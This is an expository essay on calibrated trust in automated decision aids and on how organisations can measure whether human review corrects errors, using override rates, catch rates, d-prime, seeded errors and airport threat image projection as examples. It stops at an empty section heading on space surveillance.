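# Calibrated trust in automated decision aids: when human review is a real check and when it is a rubber stamp

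## What it means for a person to oversee a decision aid

In many organisations, a computer system recommends a decision and a person approves or rejects it. In university admissions, for example, a statistical model uses an applicant's test scores, interview marks and work experience to forecast how the applicant would rank among classmates. An admissions officer looks at the forecast and the file, then signs an offer or a rejection. Suppose the university removed the officer and sent an offer to everyone whose forecast cleared a fixed mark. The value of the officer's review depends on how many applicants would then get a different letter, and whether those new decisions would be better or worse. The same is true for a radiologist reading a scan that software has marked, a judge with a risk score, or a programmer approving an AI agent's next action.

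The model in this example is a *decision aid*, a system that recommends a decision, score or classification that a person may accept or reject. The officer is the *reviewer*, the person who sees the recommendation and has the authority to change the decision. Review is a *real check* if it improves outcomes compared with following the aid automatically, and a *rubber stamp* if removing it would barely change outcomes.

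### Trust and reliance

People use "trusting the computer" to mean both what they expect of it and what they do with its advice. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of psychological and organisational research, distinguishes the two. *Trust* is an attitude, the reviewer's expectation that the aid will perform well when the outcome is uncertain and the reviewer has something to lose. *Reliance* is the observable act of following the aid's advice. Beliefs about the aid shape trust, and trust shapes the reviewer's intention to rely on it, but circumstances can prevent the reviewer from acting on that intention. An officer with forty files to clear before noon may sign forecasts they hardly believe. Another may trust the model but ignore it because opening it takes longer than reading the file.

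Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which students underestimated an automated monitor's accuracy but still relied on it too much. Eighty students worked at a simplified flight simulator. Half of them had a monitor that announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that it was fallible and that their gauges and map were always right. Afterwards they estimated that its instructions were about 82% accurate; the true figure was 94%. Yet on average they followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. A questionnaire about trust alone would have suggested that they relied on the monitor too little.

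*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable the aid is, overall and from case to case. Lee and See describe the match by three properties:

- *Calibration*, in their narrower sense, is the correspondence between the level of trust and the aid's capability. Overtrust exceeds the capability and distrust falls short of it.
- *Resolution* is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. If the university swapped a good model for one that barely beat guessing, and the officer's trust slipped only a little, resolution would be poor.
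- *Specificity* is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. An officer might trust the model's forecasts of grades and doubt its forecasts of careers, or grow warier in the year the application form changed.

Specificity probably matters most for catching errors. Suppose the model is right in nine cases out of ten, and the officer knows this and trusts every recommendation to that degree. The officer's trust is correct on average, but they can't tell which recommendations are wrong. Unless their own judgment is right more than nine times in ten, their best policy is to accept every recommendation, and their signature then provides no check. To catch errors, the officer needs some way to distinguish bad recommendations from good ones.

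That sign can come from several kinds of knowledge. Lee and See sort the information behind trust into performance (what the aid does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). A record of past performance may give only an average, but knowledge of process or purpose can give a person reason to doubt the aid in a particular case. For example, an officer who knows that the model was trained on domestic applicants has a reason to question its forecast for a foreign one.

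### Relying too much and too little

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguish two ways that reliance on automation can go wrong. *Misuse* is relying on it too much. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. *Disuse* is failing to use automation that would have helped, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers.

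False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and designers make them more likely when they ignore how rare the danger is. If an alarm detects every fault and sounds wrongly in only 1% of normal cases, but just one case in a thousand is faulty, about ten in eleven alarms will be false. Operators who learn to ignore the alarm have a reason, but they will also ignore it when the fault is real.

*Automation bias*, the kind of misuse most directly relevant to review, is the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence (a commission error) or to miss what the aid does not flag (an omission error). Skitka's students made both errors. Those with the monitor followed most of the wrong instructions and missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce. Students without a monitor, who had to watch the gauges themselves, missed 0.18 of the same six. Kahn, Probasco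 and Kinoshita (2024) apply the concept to AI in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* and warn that the bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control a system.

*Complacency* sets in earlier, when the reviewer is still supposed to be watching but pays too little attention to the aid's output because it is usually fine. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found that it arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure it. A trusting temperament does not seem to be the cause. Lee and See cite an experiment in which high scorers on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust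 to what the automation can do.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject automated advice that is better than one's own judgment. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of it. In the first, 361 participants acted as admissions officers and forecast how real business-school students had ranked among their classmates. Beforehand, some had practised on 15 applicants with feedback on their own forecasts, some had seen the model's forecasts and the true results, some had done both and some neither. Each participant then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more applicants, at a dollar for every forecast within five percentiles of the truth. Across the studies, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues'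 explanation is that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. If so, an office that shows its officers the model's errors to keep them alert may also teach them to reject good advice.

The participants in that study chose once, in advance, for all ten applicants, which is cruder than reviewing each case. Aversion to AI also looks modest on average. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from consumer studies covering 76,142 people and found an effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation against AI, which varied widely by domain and by how researchers labelled the system. According to MIT Sloan, a separate meta-analysis of more than 160 studies found that people preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment, as in forecasting a product's sales.

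### What automation leaves for people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that the design of the job does much to produce misuse and complacency, even though they can sound like failings of the person. Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

Her argument starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, usually monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it does not run properly. Taking over requires physical skill and knowledge of how the plant behaves. Both fade without use, and people build that knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens. So a once-experienced operator may become inexperienced after years of monitoring, a loss of skill that researchers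 have since tried to measure in doctors.

Operators have to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual. They also lack a feel for the current state of the plant. People who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but an operator who must act at once has no time to do so. Automation has also removed the routine work that kept operators in practice. In 1983 this loss of skill was still partly hidden, because many operators who monitored automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge doubted that later generations would have the same skills.

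Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot attend for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A worse problem is that the plant's owners installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, yet they ask the operator to check its decisions. It is then unclear whose decision should stand when the two disagree. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". She concluded that the most successful systems, where people rarely need to intervene, may need the most spending on training. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) interpret her term "irony" as a solution that increases the problem, and they apply it to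 the field's own standard remedies, including training.

Bainbridge's argument applies less strongly to the admissions officer, who does not have to act within seconds. She thought people were impressive problem solvers when they have time. The officer may also have information that the model lacks, such as a letter explaining one bad year of grades. The officer can then be right to overrule the model on that file, even if the model is more accurate on average. Bainbridge's argument is hard to reject when the reviewer has only the information given to the aid, has little time, and no longer makes such decisions unaided.

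### Three results of review

Compared with following the aid automatically, review can improve outcomes, leave them unchanged or worsen them, depending on the errors the reviewer corrects and those the reviewer adds. In Skitka's study, the monitor was right on 88 of the 100 events, so following it automatically would have scored 88. The students who worked with it averaged 88.67. They corrected about 5.6 of its 12 failures and made errors on about 5 of the events where it was right. Even this small gain is a generous estimate, because Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event, correct or not, as noticing it.

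The students without a monitor scored 83.68, so the monitor helped the students by about five points. The students added almost nothing to the monitor's performance. A university that compared its officers with and without a model might see a similar gain and wrongly conclude that the officers were checking the model.

Review worsens outcomes when a reviewer replaces good advice with a worse judgment. In all five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, the statistical model outperformed the human forecasters, so participants who chose their own forecasts over the model's could expect to do worse on average. They also cite an earlier analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour, in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average. A reviewer who overrides such an aid needs a reason specific to the case.

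Judging human review requires being able to tell a right decision from a wrong one. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that calibrated trust suits problems with settled goals and a knowable answer, but researchers have also applied it to problems with neither. In the admissions experiment, the designers defined success as an equal mix of grades, classmates' respect, the prestige of the first employer and progress at work two years on. An officer who would rather admit future teachers than future bankers will often disagree with the model, but only people who accept that definition will count those disagreements as errors. The university has to say what it wants from admissions before anyone can judge the review.

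The share of recommendations that an officer changes (the *override rate*) is weak evidence of whether the officer's review is a real check. Suppose the aid gets 990 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right and the officer overrides eight, agreeing 99.2% of the time. If all eight overrides fall on the aid's errors, 998 decisions come out right and the officer has removed four-fifths of the mistakes. If four fall on errors and four on correct recommendations, the total stays at 990. If all eight fall on correct recommendations, it drops to 982. With an aid this accurate, a good reviewer would agree with almost every recommendation. An officer who overrode 100 of them to appear diligent would reverse at least 90 correct decisions.

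## How to measure whether review changes outcomes

Suppose an aid makes recommendations in 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 900 right. Two reviewers each review all 1,000 and override 50. Reviewer A overrides 40 wrong recommendations and 10 right ones, which leaves 930 correct decisions. Reviewer B overrides 5 wrong recommendations and 45 right ones, which leaves 860. The override rate is 5% for both, so it can't be used to distinguish A's review, which is a real check, from B's, which does harm.

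B did no better than chance. One recommendation in ten is wrong, so reversing 50 cases at random would overturn, on average, 5 wrong recommendations and 45 right ones.

| Measure | Calculation | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | overrides ÷ all recommendations | 50/1,000 = 5% | 50/1,000 = 5% |
| Accuracy after review | correct final decisions ÷ all cases | 930/1,000 = 93% | 860/1,000 = 86% |
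| Catch rate | wrong recommendations overridden ÷ all wrong recommendations | 40/100 = 40% | 5/100 = 5% |
| False override rate | right recommendations overridden ÷ all right recommendations | 10/900 = 1.1% | 45/900 = 5% |
| Override precision | wrong recommendations overridden ÷ all overrides | 40/50 = 80% | 5/50 = 10% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | z(catch rate) − z(false override rate) | about 2.0 | 0 |

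### Corrected errors and spoiled decisions

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, set out the arithmetic that links overriding to accuracy. On a yes-or-no question, overriding a wrong recommendation gives the right answer and overriding a right one gives the wrong answer. It follows that

accuracy after review − accuracy of the aid = correct overrides − wrong overrides,

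with each term a share of all cases. For A this is 4% − 1%, a gain of three points. For B it is 0.5% − 4.5%, a loss of four.

Cases where the reviewer accepted the aid's answer would have ended the same way without review. An organisation that only wants to know whether review beats following the aid automatically can therefore check just the overridden cases, which here means 50 files instead of 1,000. If a question has more than two possible answers, the organisation also needs to check that each override ended in the right one, since a reviewer can replace one mistake with another.

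Finding the catch rate takes more work, because the missed errors are among the accepted cases, but it is still worth knowing. A's review improved accuracy by three points but left 60 of the aid's 100 errors uncorrected. A manager who knew only about the gain might think the office better protected than it is.

A's false override rate of 1.1% can still lower accuracy, because it applies to the aid's correct recommendations, which far outnumber its errors. Suppose A moves to an aid that is right 99% of the time and keeps the same two rates. Among 1,000 cases, A now corrects 4 of the 10 errors and spoils 11 of the 990 correct recommendations. Accuracy falls from 99% to 98.3%, even though A is no worse at the job, because A has not adjusted to the better aid.

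A rise in accuracy can also mislead, so the catch rate needs separate attention. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that a new feature may improve decisions only by making people follow more of the advice. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate responses (following right advice or overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But the explanations did not measurably help people tell good advice from bad. Participants overrode 40.0% of wrong recommendations without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be chance.

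### When an override is worth making

Accuracy counts every mistake as equally bad, which is rarely true outside an experiment. Let *B* be the gain from correcting an error and *C* the loss from spoiling a correct decision. If a share *p* of a reviewer's overrides fall on wrong recommendations, the average override is worth

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*.

This is positive when *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*), the break-even precision. With equal stakes, the break-even precision is 50%, which A exceeds at 80% and B misses at 10%. If spoiling a correct decision does nine times as much harm as correcting an error does good, the break-even precision rises to 90%, and A's review does more harm than good. If correcting an error does nine times as much good as spoiling a correct decision does harm, it falls to 10%, and B breaks even by reversing decisions at random.

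*B* and *C* usually depend on the direction of the override. Suppose that missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as recalling a healthy patient for more tests. A radiologist who changes the software's "clear" to "recall" may find a cancer but risks a needless recall, and breaks even when one in 21 such overrides (about 5%) is right. A radiologist who changes "recall" to "clear" may spare a healthy patient the tests but risks missing a cancer, and needs to be right in 20 of 21 cases (about 95%) to break even. A single precision figure that pools the two directions would be of very little use for judging either.

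The calculation also leaves out the reviewer's salary and the delay to 1,000 decisions, so review is a net loss if the overrides only break even.

### Ability and willingness to override

A reviewer may catch few errors because they can't recognise them, or because they accept recommendations despite seeing reasons to doubt them. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people distinguish a signal from noise, can be used to separate these two causes.

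Imagine that each recommendation raises some amount of doubt in the reviewer's mind. Wrong recommendations raise more doubt on average, but the two kinds overlap, because some right recommendations look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer overrides whenever the doubt passes a certain threshold. If doubt follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong recommendations, then the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's *sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

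d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate).

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(2.3%) is about −2. For A, z(40%) is −0.25 and z(1.1%) is −2.29, so d′ is about 2.0. B overrides right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, so the two terms cancel and d′ is 0.

Lowering the threshold for overriding catches more errors but can reduce accuracy. Suppose A's manager sets a target for catching errors, and A responds by overriding on weaker suspicion, with no change in sensitivity. When the catch rate reaches 70%, the false override rate is 6.7%. A then corrects 70 errors but spoils 60 correct decisions, so accuracy is 91%, two points lower than before. If missed errors and false overrides matter equally, A's original threshold was close to the best available, since no threshold would take accuracy above about 93.1% at this sensitivity.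 To do better, A would need something that makes wrong recommendations easier to recognise, such as more time or information that the aid lacks.

Calculating d′ requires knowing which recommendations were right, among both accepted and overridden cases. d′ also becomes infinite if a reviewer catches every wrong recommendation or never overrides a correct one, which happens often in small samples. It also assumes bell curves, which data from X-ray baggage screening do not fit perfectly. Reporting the catch rate and false override rate alongside d′ is safer than reporting d′ alone.

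### What the reviewer would have decided alone

When a reviewer approves a wrong recommendation, they may have dropped a correct answer because of the aid, or they may have been about to make the same mistake themselves. The final decision is the same in both cases. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that the difference matters ethically as well as practically, and that measuring it requires the reviewer to give an answer before seeing the advice.

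For answers on a numerical scale, researchers have long used the *weight of advice*:

|final answer − first answer| ÷ |advice − first answer|.

An admissions officer expects an applicant to finish at the 60th percentile of the class, sees that the model forecasts the 80th, and settles on the 75th. The officer has moved 15 of the 20 points between the first estimate and the forecast, so the weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. A value of 0 means that the officer ignored the model, and 1 means that they adopted its forecast. The measure is undefined when the first estimate and the forecast are the same. It ignores the direction of the move, so an officer who moved away from the model, to the 50th percentile, would score 0.5. It also doesn't show whether the officer was right to move.

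Schemmer and colleagues' own measures apply to right-or-wrong answers and use only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ.

- *Relative AI reliance* covers cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right. It is the share in which the person switched to the advice.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong. It is the share in which the person kept their own answer.

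Suppose that A and B had written down first answers, with these results:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| First answer and aid both right | 800 | 810 |
| First answer wrong, aid right | 100 (switched in 90) | 90 (switched in 45) |
| First answer right, aid wrong | 60 (kept own answer in 40) | 10 (kept own answer in 5) |
| First answer and aid both wrong | 40 | 90 |
| Relative AI reliance | 90% | 50% |
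| Relative self-reliance | 67% | 50% |

A's catch rate was 40%, but A kept the right answer in 67% of the cases where A initially had it. In another 40 cases, A and the aid made the same mistake, so relying on A's own judgment would not have helped. When B and the aid disagreed, B chose between their answers no better than chance.

Either measure can improve while the other gets worse. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people who saw explanations that included examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw only the features behind the advice. But the people who saw examples also had lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation, so measuring only relative AI reliance would have made the examples look like an improvement.

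The shared mistakes have caused some confusion in the literature. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Ten used what the review calls the traditional view, which counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, including cases where the person had already made the same mistake. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which leaves those cases out. The other two asked whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful. Two experiments can therefore report different amounts of "over-reliance" from identical behaviour. (Readers who want the formulas should not take them from the review's appendix, which prints the weight of advice upside down.)

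*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often a person follows the aid from how well they choose when to follow it. The *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which the person ends up with the aid's answer. A's is 110 out of 160, or 69%, and B's is 50 out of 100, or 50%. The paper then compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the aid's advice, and chooses between the two answers.

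With perfect hindsight, A could have made 960 correct decisions, since neither answer was right in the other 40 cases. An ideal decision-maker who relied on the aid as often as A did would have to side with it in 110 disagreements. The aid was right in only 100 of them, so the ideal decision-maker would make 950 correct decisions. The ten lost decisions are A's *reliance loss*, which comes from following the aid slightly too often. A actually made 930 correct decisions. The remaining 20 lost decisions are *discrimination loss*, which comes from following and overriding the aid in the wrong cases.

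B's ceiling is 910. An ideal decision-maker who followed the aid in only half of B's disagreements would reach 870, and B reached 860. So B loses 40 decisions by overriding too often and 10 by choosing the wrong cases to override. B should mostly follow the aid, and telling B how accurate it is might be enough. That would do little for A, who needs a better way to tell which recommendations are wrong.

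Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the largest possible gain from combining the two sources of advice instead of using the better one alone. That gain is 60 decisions for A and 10 for B. It also indicates how much human review could help. When they reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, they found that the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker could barely improve on it. Human review is unlikely to help much in such a setting, however diligent the reviewers are.

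Guo and colleagues also reanalyzed a second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, in which participants answered multiple-choice questions from a law school entrance test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not improve their performance further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did over-rely on it, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept, which lowering everyone's trust in the AI would not have fixed.

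Perfect hindsight overstates what reviewers could achieve, because some errors leave no sign that a reviewer could have noticed. Guo and colleagues also tried a stricter ceiling, which groups similar cases and looks for the best choice for each group, and their conclusions held. Benk and Sokol extend their objection about unsettled goals to this method, though the objection applies to almost every measure in this section.

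First answers are harder to get at work than in a laboratory. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for a first answer and 20 used novices such as crowd workers. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions never include an independent human judgment before the aid's advice arrives, and that asking for one can anchor people to their initial guess. If an office introduces first answers to measure review, it changes how the review is done. The catch rate and false override rate avoid this problem because they require only the recommendation, the final decision and the correct answer.

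### Trust questionnaires

Asking people whether they trust the aid is much easier than measuring whether their review changes outcomes. The best-known questionnaire comes from Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, which became a journal article in 2000. Earlier questionnaires were not based on data about what people mean by trust. Jian and colleagues grouped words that people associate with trust and distrust, and derived 12 statements from the groups. Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven express trust or familiarity, such as "The system is dependable".

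The scale also has weaknesses. Expert reviewers for George Mason University's database of such scales noted that the original study tested single words, although the questionnaire consists of statements, and that the study reported no test of whether the scale measures what it should. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found that the questionnaire's wording skews answers towards trust.

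Even a perfect trust questionnaire would measure only one influence on reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' scores on a scale of trust and intended reliance with how often they followed an AI system's recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

Trust also changes for reasons unrelated to the aid's reliability. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) asked 75 people to identify which of two pictures they had seen before. In each of 40 rounds, participants gave a first answer, saw an aid's recommendation, gave a final answer, learned whether it was correct and then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. Trust fell by an average of 5.0 points when a wrong recommendation led someone to abandon a right answer, but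 by only 3.7 when the person kept the right answer. A reviewer who catches a mistake may therefore learn less from it about the aid than one who lets it through.

The same experiment shows why a trust score should not be read as an estimate of reliability. Among participants whose aid was right 90% of the time, average trust at the end was 81.6 on the simple scale, 64.9 on Jian and colleagues' questionnaire and 72.1 on another. Subtracting these scores from 90 would suggest that the same people undertrusted the aid by about 8, 25 or 18 points, depending on the scale. Scores rose with the aid's reliability on all three measures, so a questionnaire can help compare groups or track changes over time. To find out whether one person's trust is calibrated, it is better to ask how many of the next 100 recommendations they expect to be right and compare the answer with the aid's record.

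### Finding out which decisions were right

Calculating catch rates, precision and sensitivity requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. Researchers running an experiment know this because they chose the cases, but an organisation has to find out, and each way of finding out misses different errors.

**Later outcomes.** The university can wait and see how its students do. This takes little effort, but the results take years to arrive and cover only the applicants who were admitted. Judges likewise learn whether defendants return to court only if they release them. Where bad outcomes are very rare, as with collisions in orbit, an organisation may learn almost nothing by waiting. Outcomes also depend partly on luck. A student whose admission was sensible may fall ill and get a poor grade, so one result is weak evidence about one decision, and the organisation has to average over many.

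In **expert re-review**, a panel re-examines a sample of files. The experts should not see the aid's recommendation or the reviewer's decision, because either could lead them into the same errors. A sample that combines overrides with randomly chosen acceptances works better than overrides alone or a purely random sample. Checking only overrides gives override precision and the net effect on accuracy, but no catch rate. A purely random sample wastes effort because errors are scarce among accepted cases. For Reviewer A, the panel could check all 50 overrides and a random fifth of the 950 acceptances. It would find 40 corrected errors among the overrides and about 12 missed errors among the 190 acceptances. Multiplying the 12 by five gives an estimated 60 missed errors, so the reviewer caught an estimated 40 of 100 errors. This catch rate is rough, since chance in drawing the sample could easily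 put it anywhere from about 30% to 57%.

**Randomly withholding advice.** In a random tenth of cases, the system could record its recommendation without showing it. If officers agree with 80% of the hidden recommendations and 95% of the visible ones, the advice has changed at least 15 decisions in every 100. The university can learn this without asking for first answers or knowing who was right. If it also learns the outcomes, it can tell whether the advice improved decisions. As in Skitka's experiment, comparing people with and without the aid shows what the aid adds to the reviewer. To measure what review adds, the university would have to score the aid's recommendations on their own, or let a random share take effect unreviewed, which few organisations would accept when the stakes are high.

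**Seeded errors.** The organisation can place recommendations it knows are wrong among the real ones and count how many the reviewer overrides, without waiting for outcomes. The system must intercept each seeded error before it affects anyone.

The number of seeded errors determines how precise the answer is. If the true catch rate is *p* and the reviewer sees *n* seeded errors, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Setting *p* to 0.4 and the margin to 0.1 gives

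*n* = 1.96² × 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 92.

It takes about 92 seeded errors to estimate a 40% catch rate to within 10 percentage points either way. Halving the margin to 5 points takes four times as many, about 369. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 40% to 50% after a training course, an office needs about 385 seeded errors before the course and 385 after. An office that relied on natural errors would need to establish the truth in about 920 cases to find 92 errors if the aid is wrong 10% of the time, and in about 9,200 cases if it is wrong 1% of the time. Many claims about how well people supervise an accurate system are based on far fewer than 92 errors.

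Seeded errors also have to resemble real ones, so mistakes the aid has actually made are a better source than recommendations flipped in randomly chosen cases. Flipping is the easiest method, but most cases are clear, so most flipped recommendations will look absurd. Reviewers will catch them, and the office will overestimate how well reviewers catch real errors. A seeding programme should also include recommendations known to be correct, because otherwise a reviewer can score 100% by overriding everything.

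### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have run a seeded-error programme for many years. Most X-ray screeners will never see a real bomb in a passenger's bag, so a system called *threat image projection* adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray pictures of between 1% and 4% of real bags. When a screener suspects a prohibited item and presses a button, the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener looks at the bag again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose detection rate falls below a set level.

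*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) covers four years of these tests at one European airport, with 1,199,838 projected images and 728 screeners. The machines had no automatic explosives detection, so the screeners were searching for threats themselves instead of overruling advice. Even so, the study is the best available guide to how seeding works at scale.

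The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items hidden in baggage. Their detection rate for projected images was higher, starting below 90% in the first two and a half years and rising over the four years. The programme therefore overstated how many real items the screeners would find. One likely reason is that some projected images look artificial. In an earlier study, screeners judged about a third of projected images unrealistic.

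The scores still helped identify the better screeners. A screener whose detection rate was one standard deviation above average had nearly one and a half times the odds of passing a covert test as an average screener. For someone who would otherwise find 79% of items, that means finding about 85%. A seeded catch rate seems more useful for comparing reviewers, or tracking them over time, than for predicting how many real errors they will catch.

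Judging an individual screener takes many images. Buser and colleagues calculated the *reliability* of the scores, which is the share of the differences between screeners that reflects skill instead of luck. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for comparing groups. Decisions that affect someone's job call for at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. That number rose over time, and by the last six months it was 324, more than 82% of screeners had seen. It rose because nearly all screeners were finding nearly everything, so their scores differed little. The data cannot show whether the screeners had improved or had come to know the images, of which the airport replaced at least 10% a year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when average detection approaches 90%.

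Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommended pooling data over long periods and keeping a large library of images that resemble the items screeners need to find. They also advised accounting for the item's angle, what lies on top of it and how cluttered the bag is. Otherwise, a screener who happens to get harder bags looks worse than a colleague.

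The airport's records contain hits and misses on projected images but no usable false alarm rate, because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized bottles of liquid. Without that rate, analysts can't calculate d′ or rule out that a screener with a high hit rate just rejects a lot of bags. Some systems solve this by showing stored images of complete bags, only some of which contain a threat.

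### Why people miss rare targets

Projection is also meant to counter the *prevalence effect*, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Screeners who almost never see a threat become more willing to call a bag clear. Projecting threats onto a few per cent of bags makes threats less rare and gives screeners regular feedback they would not otherwise get.

The two-curve model of doubt suggests that some of the effect is a reasonable response to the odds rather than laziness. If the aid is wrong in 10% of cases, an ideal reviewer with A's sensitivity who wants as many correct decisions as possible would set a threshold that catches about 47% of its errors. If the aid is wrong in 1% of cases, the same reviewer, just as perceptive and careful, would catch only about 11%, because most suspicious-looking recommendations are right and the best threshold is therefore much higher.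 When one missed error matters more than many false alarms, as with bombs, the organisation has to tell reviewers so and reward them accordingly, because a reviewer who aims for overall accuracy will miss most of the rare errors.

This complicates the use of seeded errors, because adding them makes errors more common and may raise the catch rate that the organisation wants to measure. At the airport, 2.9% of bags carried a projected threat, far more than would carry a real one. If an aid is wrong once in 1,000 cases and the office seeds errors at 3%, reviewers will meet about 30 seeded errors for each real one. The measured catch rate then describes review with seeding. That is acceptable if the seeding continues, but the office can't run a one-month test, find a catch rate of 60% and assume it will last after the test ends. Buser and colleagues add that screeners who meet threats only as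 projections may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no projected image. This is one reason they advise airports to keep running covert tests.

The system records when each image appeared, so the data can also show when attention fades. A study described in *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss aviation security research centre CASRA, found that under high workload the detection rate fell by 2% after ten minutes and then declined faster as the shift went on. This decline came sooner than the half-hour limit Bainbridge cited for watching a quiet display.

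### Review times and click logs

Most organisations do not seed errors, but their software already records what reviewers do. A typical log contains the recommendation, the final decision, the time between them and the documents the reviewer opened. An analyst can use this log to calculate how override rates vary between reviewers, hours of the day and versions of the aid.

Logs are most persuasive as evidence that review did not happen. If an officer approves a 40-page application four seconds after opening it, they have not read it. If they never open the file, they cannot have used anything in it that the aid lacked. Logs are much weaker evidence that review did happen, because an officer whose file stayed open for 20 minutes may have been reading it closely or may have been away from the desk. A quick approval can also be a good decision if the case is easy and the aid is right.

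In *Quantifying Compliance and Reliance Trust Behaviors to Influence Trust in Human-Automation Teams*, Boubin, Rusnock and Bindewald (2017) measured trust using only logs. Thirty-six people played a game in which they steered spaceships to planets, and an automated agent drew a route for any ship the player had left alone for two seconds. The researchers counted a route as accepted if the player did not redraw it. Players accepted 79.3% of routes when the agent imitated their own style, 76.3% when it drew straight lines and 63.8% when it drew wavy ones.

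These figures show which agent people tolerated, but not which routes they should have accepted. All three agents ignored other ships and penalty zones, so a good player would have redrawn some of the routes. The log also has the same entry whether a player inspected a route and approved of it or was busy elsewhere on the screen and never saw it. An office that counts every unchanged recommendation as "reviewed and approved" has the same problem.

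Reviewers A and B could leave identical logs, with the same 50 overrides, the same median time per case and the same documents opened. A sudden change in a log is still a good reason to look closer. If the median review time halves in the month after an office raises its daily quota, the office should check some files. Timings are more useful when the office also has seeded errors, because it can compare how long reviewers spent on the errors they caught and the ones they missed. If they mostly missed errors in cases they rushed, more time might help. If they spent just as long on the errors they missed, they looked and did not see the problem, and a minimum review time would only slow them down.

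## Space surveillance operators and automated tracking

Working satellites share their orbits with dead ones, spent rocket stages and fragments of both. Space surveillance involves finding these objects, tracking them and predicting where they will go. The Aerospace Corporation's *Space Situational Awareness* explains that tracking data let analysts predict close approaches and warn satellite operators in time to move their satellites. Software does most of the tracking and prediction, and people decide what to investigate, report or avoid. They get very little feedback on those decisions because hardly any predicted close approaches end in a collision.

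### From observations to warnings

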